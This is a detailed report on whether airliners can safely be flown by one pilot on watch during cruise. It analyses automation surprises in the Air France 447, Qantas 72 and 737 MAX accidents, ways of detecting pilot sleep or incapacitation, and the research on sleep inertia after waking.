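The captain returned when the instruments were hardest to interpret. The altimeter showed about the same height as when he had left ten minutes earlier, and the cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, the one figure that would have shown him what was wrong. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but they could not describe what had led to it. He would have had to question them about the past minute and a half to find out, and BEA concludes that the urgency and the stress in the co-pilot's voice prevented that.

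The stall warning misled him too. It had sounded for 54 seconds and he must have heard it on his way in, but it stopped as he entered. The computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without a valid reading there is no warning. The aircraft was by then so deeply stalled that its measured speed kept falling below that limit. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he then mistakenly pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped.

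It was probably already too late when the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection. The angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, and BEA doubts that any crew could have recovered unless it was very determined and clearly understood the situation. The co-pilots, who were both busy, had not called him for the first 45 seconds. A pilot flying alone would have to control the aircraft, diagnose the fault and remember to call for help.

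#### What if nobody had touched the controls?

BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection without the co-pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little, so for that short time it would have held its altitude better if the co-pilot had not touched the controls.

The aircraft could not have continued like that for long. In this version of alternate law, a pilot has to correct any roll by hand. The autothrust had also been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, which locked the engines at a fan speed of 84%, below the roughly 95% needed for level flight. BEA points out that an A330 in this state with too little thrust will lose speed and eventually stall even if nobody moves the sidestick.

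All three speed displays were correct again within about a minute. The autopilot might then have been able to resume, but someone has to press a button to re-engage it. Automatic re-engagement would also be dangerous. The BEA found that crews on two earlier flights had switched the autopilot back on when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

### Qantas 72: a dive the pilots could not stop

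Qantas flight 72, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, in clear weather at 37,000 feet. The captain had returned from a rest break at 04:33 UTC. At 04:39 the first officer left for his break, and a second officer took his seat. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a rare hardware fault that exposed a gap in the flight control software.

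At 04:40:26 one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values in short bursts, or spikes. It probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings, which can hardly both be right, sounded on and off. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those.

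The captain did not trust the aircraft's indications and had the second officer call the first officer back. At 04:42:27, while the second officer was on the interphone, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds, after which the aircraft responded normally. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he had it climbing back towards 37,000 feet. A second, milder dive followed at 04:45:08, and the sidestick again had no effect at first.

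The first dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

#### How the false data passed the filter

The flight control computers did have a defence against a faulty sensor. They received three independent angle-of-attack values and processed them as follows:

1. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
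2. If one of those two departed sharply from the others, the computers stopped using the new readings and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they returned to the current readings.

This works for a single spike, which has gone by the time the 1.2 seconds are up, and for many patterns of repeated spikes. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first arrives just as the filter starts accepting data again. FlightGlobal explained that the computers then treated the spike as valid data. They calculated that the angle of attack was dangerously high and lowered the nose.

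Airbus had reviewed, analysed, tested and simulated the design in the early 1990s without finding the gap. Nobody had considered frequent spikes from one unit. In over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, this was the only time the gap affected an aircraft's path. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added other consistency checks, and that Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009.

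The case weakens the argument that trouble-free hours can prove automation safe. Certification standards allow a serious effect if it is rare enough, and the design still met them after the accident. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and found its frequency acceptable.

#### What the pilots could do

The pilots could neither foresee the dives nor override them. Before the first dive, no message had indicated a problem with the flight controls. Afterwards, the messages scrolled too fast for the pilots to work through, and they could not silence the alarms. The faulty unit worked normally after somebody switched it off and on again, but the actions listed on the screen did not include that step. Engineers on the ground suggested switching off one of the flight control computers instead, but this made no difference.

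The captain switched off the autothrust in case false data reached the engines, and flew by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. During the descent, the captain made wide, cautious turns so that another dive would do less harm. They landed at 05:32, 50 minutes after the first dive. According to the ATSB, the crew divided the work among three people: one flew, one spoke to controllers and engineers, and one dealt with the cabin and, during the descent, with a pressurisation fault.

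The first officer, the third of them, had been gone for only about three minutes when the aircraft dived. He had been awake enough to leave his seat, but he did not reach the cockpit until 04:47:40, more than five minutes after the dive began.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an unknown function

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Nobody survived either accident. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and aviation authorities grounded the type worldwide after the second crash.

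The MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it to make the aircraft's pitch behaviour and the feel of its control column match the previous 737. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail that sets the aircraft's balance. It took its angle of attack from one sensor. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed.

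Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, retell the Lion Air flight from the pilots' side, using the findings of the Indonesian investigation. It went wrong before MCAS did anything:

1. As the aircraft lifted off, the sensor on the left supplied a false angle of attack. The captain's **stick shaker**, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and did not stop.
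2. Seconds later, alerts appeared for disagreements in airspeed, altitude and control feel. Each showed that the left and right sides differed. None showed which side was wrong.
3. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond at first and then had trouble finding it. There is no evidence that they ever completed it.
4. The pilots retracted the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at take-off, as they would on any flight. This armed MCAS, which began to push the nose down.
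5. The captain had the flaps partly extended again, and MCAS stopped. If the flaps had stayed there, the aircraft could have landed safely.
6. The flaps came up again, without any recorded discussion. MCAS resumed. Each time it lowered the nose, the captain raised it with a thumb switch on the control column, and he did not mention that he was doing so.
7. After 21 activations he asked the first officer to take control. The aircraft was balanced and flying. MCAS activated again, the first officer used the thumb switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

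The captain had found an action that worked, perhaps without being fully aware of it, but he did not pass on this knowledge when he handed over the controls. Although the first officer had been awake in the next seat all along, he may not have known about the aircraft's main problem when he took over.

Barshi and colleagues also found a hazard in the controls that closely fits the definition of mode confusion. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor from turning the stabiliser nose-down, which protects the pilots if the autopilot fails. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cut-out whenever MCAS was active. Whether pulling back stopped the motor therefore depended on which system was driving it, and nothing in the cockpit showed the pilot which one that was. The result would look random to a pilot, even though the designers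 could predict it exactly.

Telling the Lion Air crew about MCAS might not have been enough. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about it, and their training had reminded them of the procedure for disabling it, but they also lost their aircraft. Pilots need to be told about a function, but they must also recognise when it is acting, despite a shaking control column and several alerts that all have the same hidden cause.

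### Last defence or weak link?

| Flight | Trigger | What the cockpit announced | Time available | Did the pilots help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Ice in the speed probes | That the autopilot had disconnected, but not why | 46 seconds from the disconnection to the continuous stall warning | No. They turned a brief loss of data into a stall |
| Qantas 72 | Spikes from one air data unit, and a gap in the filter | Many faults, but no warning of a dive | Two minutes from the disconnection to the first dive, then none | Yes, though they could not prevent the injuries |
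| Lion Air 610 | One faulty angle-of-attack sensor | A false stall warning and several disagreements, but not MCAS | Enough for the captain to counter 21 activations | Yes, until the captain handed over control |

Pilots' unions and manufacturers can both use the accidents in the table to support their case, whether that pilots are the last defence against an accident or that they are the least reliable part of the system, respectively.

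Qantas 72 is the strongest case for keeping pilots. The captain noticed that two warnings contradicted each other, compared three sets of instruments and stopped using the one that was wrong. The computers also had three angle-of-attack readings to compare, but they acted on the false one. They were faster than the captain, but he could doubt a reading for reasons that nobody had programmed in advance. He deserves only limited credit for stopping the dives, since each dive command lasted less than two seconds and his first pull on the stick had no effect. He contributed most by flying the aircraft afterwards, when he could not trust the automation to do it.

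Air France 447 is the best case against pilots. The aircraft was intact, its engines worked, and its speed readings were back within about a minute. Based on a simulation, the BEA attributed the fatal climb to the co-pilot's inputs. Defenders of automation can also cite the fall in accident rates since highly automated airliners arrived in the 1980s, which Ranaudo (2019), in *Startled*, traces in figures from Boeing and the UN's aviation body. But those airliners all had pilots, so the figures show that pilots do better with more automation and don't measure how automation performs alone.

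A better test is whether another crew would have done the same, and BEA found mixed evidence on this. Other A330 crews who lost their airspeed readings had also failed to use the procedure for it, and almost all who heard a brief stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those failures therefore belonged to the training and the cockpit as much as to the pilots. BEA found the co-pilot's first sharp pull on the sidestick easy to understand as a reaction to the shock, but could offer only possible reasons why he kept pulling.

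A single surprise can defeat safeguards that look separate, a risk that ordinary reliability figures miss. If the airspeed readings were lost, pilots were expected to control the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the procedure. On Air France 447 the same shock disabled both steps, and each failure made the other worse. Having two pilots gives some protection, because one may keep a clear head when the other does not, and the second co-pilot did notice the climb and ask for a descent. Under eMCO, one pilot would have to do both steps alone until the other was awake and ready.

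How well pilots handle a surprise depends partly on their training. Neither co-pilot on Air France 447 had practised flying by hand at high altitude, and their only simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed had included none of the warning messages that appeared that night. Ranaudo describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology with 20 airline pilots. Ten practised one kind of failure at a time and knew in advance what it would be. The other ten practised failures in mixed order and knew only that something would fail. All 20 then flew the same surprise test in a simulator, with a weakened engine, a less effective rudder and a crosswind. Nine of the ten who had trained with unpredictable failures landed successfully, compared with two of the other ten.

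The difference is large for such a small study. The two groups took about equally long to report the failures, so the training seems to have improved how the pilots responded to a problem rather than how quickly they noticed it. However, the pilots rated their startle as only slight to moderate, and they were sitting at the controls when the trouble began. The benefit may not be as large for a pilot who has to be fetched from a bunk.

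### Surprises that never become accidents

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often pilots fail to resolve an automation surprise, because investigators rarely write reports about surprises that the crew resolved. If Dutch pilots each experience about three surprises a year, almost all surprises leave no official record.

BEA studied 13 events before Air France 447 in which an A330 or A340 had false airspeed readings in cruise and for which it had crew reports and flight data. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The false readings lasted for up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Air France 447. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude, and all got the autopilot back.

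Judging by the accident and the other 13 events together, pilots seem to nearly always handle frozen speed probes. The accident alone would give the impression that they cannot. The true proportion is unknown because BEA left out several other events for lack of information, and some crews probably reported nothing.

None of the 13 crews that survived applied the official procedure either, and four did not recognise that their airspeed was unreliable. Most held their normal cruise attitude or descended a little, and waited. In another event, in 2003, a crew on the Brazilian airline TAM reacted violently. Both pilots pulled up, and one moved the sidestick as far as it would go. They pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. If they had reacted more slowly to that warning, they might have crashed as the Air France crew did.

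BEA found that Air France, Airbus and the authorities had known that the probes could ice up and were working on better ones. They regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path in these incidents. Nobody noticed that crews were not using the procedure. A safety case for eMCO could repeat this mistake if it counted uneventful flights but left out what the pilots did on them.

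The filter also hides failures of automation that happened to be harmless. The air data fault behind Qantas 72 occurred on two other flights, in 2006 and December 2008, and neither aircraft dived. Rescues by automation are just as easy to miss, because if the computers in normal law stop a pilot from pulling up too far, the flight continues and there may be nothing to investigate.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns what happens when the pilot is asleep. On every flight that BEA examined for a loss of speed readings, pilots were there to take over when the automation stopped. Its report has only the 49-second simulation to show what such an aircraft does when nobody responds.

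## Detecting that the only pilot on watch is asleep or unwell

An attentive pilot may touch nothing for many minutes in cruise, just like a pilot who is asleep or unconscious. A colleague in the next seat can usually tell the difference. Under eMCO, a device or another person has to notice instead, and soon enough to get the resting pilot up before a pilot has to act.

### Why a lone pilot may doze off

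Pilots spend most of a quiet cruise watching for rare events, and people get worse at noticing such events the longer they watch. Boredom and the time of day make this worse. The pressure to sleep is strongest between about two and six in the morning, when many long-haul flights are over an ocean. A pilot who is fighting sleep may slip into **microsleeps**, which Daleo (2026, *Survey*) describes as episodes of sleep lasting a few seconds.

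Nobody knows how strong these effects would be under eMCO. In a literature review for EASA, *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues (2024) found 21 peer-reviewed articles of sufficient quality and ten other reports, but none adequately tested what happens to a pilot alone in the cockpit for a long time. Studies of current long-haul flights can't answer this question, because the pilots in them always had company. The longer rests possible under eMCO might help. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) note that each pilot would get a longer rest if two people shared the available time instead of three or four. But they doubt that anyone can yet say whether the extra sleep would keep a pilot alert when alone on watch at night.

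Illness can be just as hard to notice. In *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, another study for EASA, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) describe incapacitation as total or partial, and as obvious or subtle. A seizure is total, and obvious to anyone in the next seat. A pilot affected by mild oxygen shortage, fatigue or a family crisis may still sit upright and answer the radio, but react slowly and make poor decisions. They also count a pilot who falls asleep from fatigue as fully incapacitated, although the usual international definition covers only medical fitness.

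### How often it happens

In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, published a survey of about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries. Walsh (2026) reported in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* that 76.8% of them had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks.

EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) reports that the 76.8% had chosen at least one item from a list that combined brief unintended sleep, head nodding and difficulty staying alert. This includes pilots who struggled to stay awake but never slept, so the share who actually fell asleep could be much lower. Pilots also chose whether to take part, and those with a grievance about fatigue had more reason to. A similar ECA survey found 75% in 2023, according to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns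 over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023), but its sample was also self-selected, so the agreement between the two surveys doesn't show that either sample was representative.

The answers about reporting may matter more for eMCO. When fatigue made them unfit for duty, 24.2% of respondents usually flew anyway and did not report it. Only 11.9% trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system. An operator therefore can't assume that a tired pilot will decline a lone watch or end one early.

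Roelen and colleagues ran their own survey of pilots in late 2023 and received 6,300 usable replies through European airlines and pilots' organisations. They asked which kinds of incapacitation or impairment the pilots had seen in their careers, and 4,161 gave answers specific enough to classify. Fatigue was the most common, mentioned by 38.9% of these pilots, followed by gastroenteritis (27.5%), infectious diseases (13.8%) and ear, nose and throat problems (10.4%). Many wrote that they had fallen asleep, or watched a colleague fall asleep, several times.

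The same pilots reported taking control from a totally incapacitated colleague once in 10,000 flight hours on average, and from a subtly incapacitated one once in 1,667. The first rate is more than 200 times the 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours that Roelen and colleagues take from American airline data. (Their conclusion gives the same figure per ten million hours, apparently by mistake.) The pilots' rate is higher partly because they used "incapacitated" more loosely than doctors do and included fatigue. A few very high answers also raised the average, and the standard deviation for total incapacitation was seven times the mean. Neither source gives a usable rate for the most important event here, a pilot falling asleep while alone on watch.

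### Batik Air 6723: both pilots asleep

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 were asleep for almost half an hour during a flight from Kendari to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators treated this as a serious incident in KNKT's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025).

The crew had flown to Kendari in the early hours of that morning. Before departure, the co-pilot, who had month-old twins at home, told the captain that he had not been getting enough sleep. According to Tempo's *The Chronology of Indonesia's Batik Air Pilots Mid-flight Snooze* (2024), the captain offered him a nap during that flight, and he took it.

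Petchenik writes in *Batik Air A320 PK-LUV* that on the return flight the captain took a turn at controlled rest shortly after the aircraft reached 36,000 feet, woke at 01:22 UTC and asked whether the co-pilot wanted to rest. The captain later went back to sleep, leaving the co-pilot alone on watch, and the co-pilot unintentionally fell asleep too.

A few minutes after the co-pilot's last radio transmission, controllers in Jakarta called the aircraft and got no answer. It stayed level but ended up around 80 nautical miles off its route, according to the summary in *A320, en-route, southeast of Karimunjawa Indonesia, 2024*. The captain woke 28 minutes after that last transmission, found the aircraft off course and the co-pilot asleep, and woke him. The captain then answered the controllers and corrected the flight path, as SBS's *Airline to be investigated after pilots doze off during flight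 carrying* (2024) reports from the preliminary findings. The aircraft landed safely.

Controllers had evidence of trouble within minutes, but their radio calls did not wake either pilot. A detector is useful only if it sets off an alarm that will wake someone. A computer could use information available on the aircraft to detect unanswered calls and a growing distance from the planned route, without a sensor on either pilot. But it would have had less evidence if the aircraft had stayed on its route while no controller needed to call.

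### What a colleague can do

Airline pilots learn to watch one another for signs of incapacitation. Under the "two communication rule", a pilot should strongly suspect subtle incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one when the aircraft has also strayed significantly from its normal flight profile.

In a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues, which Roelen and colleagues cite, one pilot simulated subtle incapacitation and the other took an average of 90 seconds to notice, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes.

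Ninety seconds is a useful but old standard, and it is slightly too lenient for an automated detector because a colleague in the next seat can take the controls at once. To give the same protection, the detector would have to be faster, or the aircraft would have to fly safely without a pilot for longer.

### Six ways to detect a failing pilot

No one has yet shown that any automatic method reliably detects incapacitated airline pilots. The comparison below is therefore based mainly on how each method works, and the delays are estimates.

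| Method | What it can catch | Likely delay | Causes of false alarms | What it misses | Acceptability to pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Closed eyes, drowsiness, staring | Seconds to several minutes, depending on how certain it must be | Glasses, changing light, drooping eyelids, a turned head | Illness or confusion with normal eye movements | A camera points at the face throughout |
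| Heart sensors | Cardiac arrest and some rhythm disturbances | Seconds to minutes | Movement, talking, a loose strap | A sleeping or confused pilot with a normal pulse | Chest electrodes are intrusive, and the data are medical |
| Brain sensors | Sleep, and possibly unconsciousness | Seconds to minutes | Electromagnetic interference, poor contact | Illness that barely affects brain activity | The pilot must wear electrodes or a headset |
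| Response button | A pilot who cannot respond | Up to one interval plus the time allowed to respond | A busy pilot who overlooks the prompt | Short sleeps between prompts, poor judgement | Simple, but repetitive |
| Unusual-input detection | Confused or inappropriate actions | Until the pilot next does something wrong | Unusual but sensible actions | A pilot who does nothing | Nothing to wear, but software judges every action |
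| Cabin-crew visit every 15 minutes | Sleep and visible illness | 7.5 minutes on average, 15 at most | Few, since the visitor can ask | Anything brief or subtle | Familiar, but interrupts both people |

**Eye tracking** comes closest to what a colleague sees. In the survey by Roelen and colleagues, closed eyes were the sign pilots most often reported noticing when they questioned a colleague's fitness to fly. A camera can check for closed eyes continuously, but the pilot may only be blinking, rubbing an eye or looking down. A longer delay before the warning reduces these mistakes. Roelen and colleagues describe this trade-off for physiological sensors in general. Sensitive settings cause many false warnings, while strict ones may not trigger a warning until a pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes, long after a microsleep would have ended.

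**Heart sensors** give one very clear signal, the absence of a heartbeat, but a loose electrode can produce the same signal. Chest electrodes are the most accurate, while wrist devices are more comfortable but less precise. Developers have also proposed sensors in the seat. Changes in heart rate can indicate stress or fatigue, but interpreting them requires a reference recording of about five minutes while the pilot sits still. Some doctors call smartwatch readings "smartwatch monsters" because arm movements and electromagnetic interference can look like heart trouble.

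**Brain sensors** are better suited to detecting sleep, since electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, can distinguish concentration from dozing. A full set of electrodes takes time to fit and usually needs gel, but newer devices use only a few electrodes on the forehead or around the ear. Hospitals use a related technique, bispectral index monitoring, to measure the depth of anaesthesia. Its software was not designed to detect unconsciousness, however, and would take a long time to develop for a cockpit. Near-infrared sensors, which measure oxygen in the brain's blood supply, suffer less from interference but respond slowly.

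**A response button** needs simpler technology. Many trains have a "dead man's switch" that the driver must operate regularly. If the driver doesn't, a warning sounds, and then the brakes come on. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor works similarly but without a special button. It records when the pilots last used certain switches and the radio, and displays the message PILOT RESPONSE if they have used none of them for a set time.

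The difficulty is choosing how often to prompt the pilot. If a light comes on at regular intervals and the pilot has one minute to respond, detecting sleep after 90 seconds on average would require a prompt every minute, or 150 prompts in a 150-minute segment. With 15 minutes between prompts, the average delay would be eight and a half minutes. Roelen and colleagues think pilots could press less often than train drivers do, but they warn of strain injuries and of people learning to respond automatically. An unconscious driver's weight can also hold a pedal down, as happened in the Waterfall rail accident in Australia in 2003.

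Airbus tested a monitor of this kind in the early 2000s. If the pilots did not use the aircraft's systems for a selected period, it gave a visual alert, then a sound after another minute without activity. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably, and that the system might also need to measure eye movements. This is to be expected in cruise, where a capable pilot may have no reason to press anything.

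**Unusual-input detection** looks for inappropriate pilot inputs rather than a lack of input. Researchers have described software that would compare a pilot's inputs with the flight path, weather and terrain, advise the pilot of a mismatch, and warn more strongly as the situation became urgent. Nobody has put it into practice, and its designers intended it for a two-pilot cockpit. It could in principle catch subtle cases that the other devices miss. But a healthy pilot who misunderstands the automation also makes inputs that do not fit the situation, so the software would have trouble telling a sick pilot from a surprised one, although either might need a colleague's help.

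**Cabin-crew visits** require no new equipment. Visits every 15 minutes would have brought somebody into the Batik Air cockpit at least 13 minutes before the captain woke. Viva's *KNKT Reveals Investigation of Pilot, Co-pilot Fall Asleep on Flight* reports that KNKT recommended after the incident that the airline write detailed procedures for cockpit checks. A flight attendant can ask a question and notice pale skin or a slurred answer. But such frequent visits would mean opening the locked cockpit door ten times per segment at night, when the cabin crew are also tired and may be taking turns to rest. A pilot could also fall asleep a minute after a visit.

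Roelen and colleagues conclude that no single method reliably detects every kind of incapacitation and that an operator would have to combine several. Letting any one device raise the alarm catches more cases but also brings in every device's false alarms. There are fewer false alarms if two devices must agree, but the system then misses a heart attack that only the heart sensor can detect. A sensible compromise might be to let any device prompt the pilot on watch, and to wake the other pilot if the first doesn't respond.

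### A worked example of false alarms

A detector that seems very accurate can still raise mostly false alarms, because a pilot on watch is nearly always awake. Take these assumptions, which are illustrative and probably flatter present technology:

- An eMCO segment lasts 150 minutes.
- The lone pilot falls asleep on one segment in 100.
- The detector checks the pilot every minute and catches 99% of sleeps.
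- In each minute with an alert pilot, it has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of every other minute.

The chance of a segment passing without a false alarm is 0.999 to the power of 150, or about 86%. Over 1,000 segments, the pilot falls asleep on ten, and the detector catches nearly all of them. On the other 990, it raises at least one false alarm on about 138. Of the roughly 148 segments with an alarm, only about one in 15 involves a sleeping pilot.

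The ratio of false alarms to real cases is far worse for medical incapacitation. At 0.45 cases per million flight hours, one would occur in about 890,000 segments, and the same detector would raise false alarms on more than 120,000 of them.

If every alarm woke the resting pilot, then in one segment in seven that pilot would lose some of the sleep that eMCO is supposed to provide. Pilots would also learn to expect that nothing was wrong when they were woken. If the system prompts the pilot on watch first, an alert pilot can answer a false alarm by pressing a button, without waking the resting pilot. But a pilot whom the prompt has just woken can also press the button and then fall asleep again, so the system would need to call the resting pilot when responses are repeated or late.

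Waiting for three positive checks in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but drooping eyelids that cause a false positive from the camera in one minute will probably cause another in the next. The wait would also delay a true alarm to about three minutes, twice the average in the 1971 simulation.

Roelen and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major" under European certification rules, which means it may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. In the same example, a pilot who falls asleep on one segment in 100 does so once in 250 hours. If the detector misses 1% of these sleeps, it fails once in 25,000 hours, four times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, it could miss no more than one sleep in 400.

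At the American rate, medical incapacitation would be rare enough to stay within that limit without a detector. So how good the detector must be depends mostly on how often lone pilots fall asleep, which nobody has measured. Roelen and colleagues therefore want the system to detect severe fatigue, even though regulators normally deal with fatigue separately.

### What aviation doctors would require

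Simons and colleagues take a stricter view of sudden illness. They argue that loss of consciousness in the only pilot on watch might be a "catastrophic" failure, because that pilot might be unable to wake the other pilot in time. European rules require such failures to be extremely improbable and never to result from a single fault. On that view, a poor detector is not acceptable just because heart attacks and strokes are rare. Ries Simons worked on both papers, so the disagreement is more a sign that the classification is unsettled than a dispute between rival groups.

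Their first demand is a new way to assess medical risk. Under the current "1% rule", doctors accept roughly a 1% chance per year that an airline pilot will become incapacitated, because they assume that a second pilot in the cockpit reduces the danger by a factor of 1,000. Nobody has calculated this factor for when the second pilot is asleep. Existing rules would also exclude pilots over 60 and those whose medical certificates allow them to fly only with a qualified co-pilot.

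Stricter medical examinations would solve only part of the problem. According to Roelen and colleagues, 50% to 70% of in-flight medical incapacitations come from stomach upsets, headaches and blocked ears or sinuses, which an examination can't predict. Many of these develop gradually enough for the pilot to call for help. A detector matters more for the rest, which include strokes, seizures and heart attacks. Examinations also miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences.

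The same fear could lead pilots to oppose sensors that record their pulse or brain activity. European data protection law and national rules on medical confidentiality may also prohibit such monitoring outside medical treatment or an approved study. An operator would have to decide who may see the data, and whether a doctor or an employer could ground a pilot because of an irregular heartbeat on the previous flight.

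Simons and colleagues also want a realistic solution for toilet breaks. Most healthy pilots can wait two or three hours, but caffeine, an enlarged prostate, menstruation or a stomach upset can make a break urgent, and delaying it can impair thinking. They regard nappies and urine collectors as unacceptable for airline pilots. The pilot would therefore have to wake the colleague and end the segment. If the pilot left without doing so, a detector would have to distinguish an empty seat from a lost camera signal.

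Before eMCO is certified, they would require dedicated software to detect incapacitation, thorough tests of its reliability, and automation that keeps the flight safe until the resting pilot can take over. They also call for research on how monotony and the pressure to sleep between two and six in the morning together affect a pilot flying alone. A realistic experiment would put lone pilots in a simulator for an uneventful flight through those hours and record how long they stayed awake.

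## Waking a pilot and allowing for sleep inertia

An alarm can wake a pilot in seconds, but the grogginess of sleep inertia takes much longer to pass. EASA had assumed that it lasts 30 minutes on average and that nobody should expect a pilot to act or make decisions in that time. Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of sleep inertia*, tested both assumptions against 70 published studies.

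### What people do badly after waking

In one of those studies, people completed fewer sums just after waking from a full night in bed than they did later, after 26 hours without sleep.

Sleep inertia slows people down more consistently than it reduces their accuracy. Of the 21 studies that compared the two effects, 12 found that speed suffered more and eight found that both suffered about equally. Accuracy suffered more in only one study, whose participants had had almost no deep sleep. People seem to protect their accuracy by taking longer. A pilot who has just woken may therefore reach the right answer if the problem can wait, but is in more danger when it needs a quick response.

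Researchers have not established which kinds of thinking sleep inertia impairs most. Of four studies that examined task difficulty, two found that inertia impaired performance more on simple tasks, and two found the opposite. Airlines therefore have no scientific basis for listing the jobs that a pilot may safely do in the first half hour after waking.

Only two of the 70 studies tested decision-making. In the first, researchers woke volunteers twice in a night and had them play a fire chief sending trucks and helicopters to simulated wildfires. The volunteers performed about 50% below their best for the first three minutes and had recovered most of their ability after 20 minutes.

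The second used reservists training as junior officers, who had 15 minutes to plan, on paper, a response to a surprise attack. Halfway through, the situation changed and they needed a new plan. Ten began just after 3 a.m., six minutes after waking from three hours' sleep. Another ten did the exercise in the morning, more than an hour after waking from a normal night's sleep. Eight of the first group failed, compared with three of the second. Four of the first group could not deal with the change at all, while everyone in the second group could. The first group could still use well-drilled skills, such as recognising a threat, but were worse at judging which information mattered and how to use the available forces.

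The reservists' exercise combined sleep inertia with short sleep and a bad hour of the night, so it can't show how much of the harm came from inertia alone. It still represents an ocean crossing fairly well, because a pilot could face all three at once there.

A quick response does not prove that someone is fit to take control. In an automated-driving simulator, all the drivers who had been asleep took back control within the 15 seconds allowed, but for the next three to five minutes they strayed in their lane by as much as 25 centimetres. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% had strayed by five centimetres in the same simulator.

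In 2011 the first officer of Air Canada flight 878 returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap on board, and passengers were hurt in the incident that followed. According to Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the incident report identified sleep inertia as the main cause. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, also link sleep inertia to the 2010 Air India Express 812 accident, citing it as an example of poor decisions by crew members who had rested in flight. These cases show that the hazard exists outside the laboratory, but not how often a pilot wakes and makes a poor decision without serious consequences.

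### What makes it worse

Lack of sleep beforehand has one of the largest effects on sleep inertia. In one experiment, people who could sleep eight hours in every 24 recovered within 20 minutes of waking. When people could sleep only 5.6 hours, they were still performing below normal after 70 minutes, because they started from a worse state rather than recovering more slowly.

Sleep inertia also depends on the time of day, and is most severe when people wake near the low point of the body clock. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* puts this low point between about three and five in the morning for someone who normally sleeps from eleven to seven. In one study, inertia after waking around then still passed within 20 minutes, as it did at other times of day.

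The evidence that deep sleep causes severe inertia is mixed, although it is the usual explanation. Fischer and colleagues found 12 studies that had looked for a connection, and only half of them found one. A device that waited for light sleep before sounding the alarm might therefore achieve little, and it would be useless in an emergency, when the alarm can't wait. Some evidence suggests that younger adults and people who naturally sleep late have more trouble with inertia, but only four studies examined such individual differences.

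At night, a person who has just woken usually performs worse than one who never went to bed. Nine of the ten night-time experiments that compared the two found this, even though the people who stayed up were getting more tired. Once the inertia had passed, however, people who had napped were more alert or performed better in ten of 12 studies, for anything from half an hour to four hours after waking. Under eMCO, an airline would accept worse performance from a pilot for the first half hour after waking in exchange for better performance afterwards, which is a good trade if nothing goes wrong in that first half hour.

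### How firm is the figure of 35 minutes?

Sleep inertia ended within 35 minutes of waking in 36 of the 45 studies that measured its duration. Fischer and colleagues therefore recommended that EASA use 35 minutes as the average duration.

Sleep inertia lasted 35 minutes or less in four-fifths of the studies, so that figure is an upper limit for those studies, not an average. Many found that it lasted 20 minutes or less, and some daytime naps produced none. In the remaining studies, hospital doctors who had slept on call still reacted slowly an hour after waking, and people who had napped for half an hour until 4 a.m. were still slow at the last test, 47 minutes after waking.

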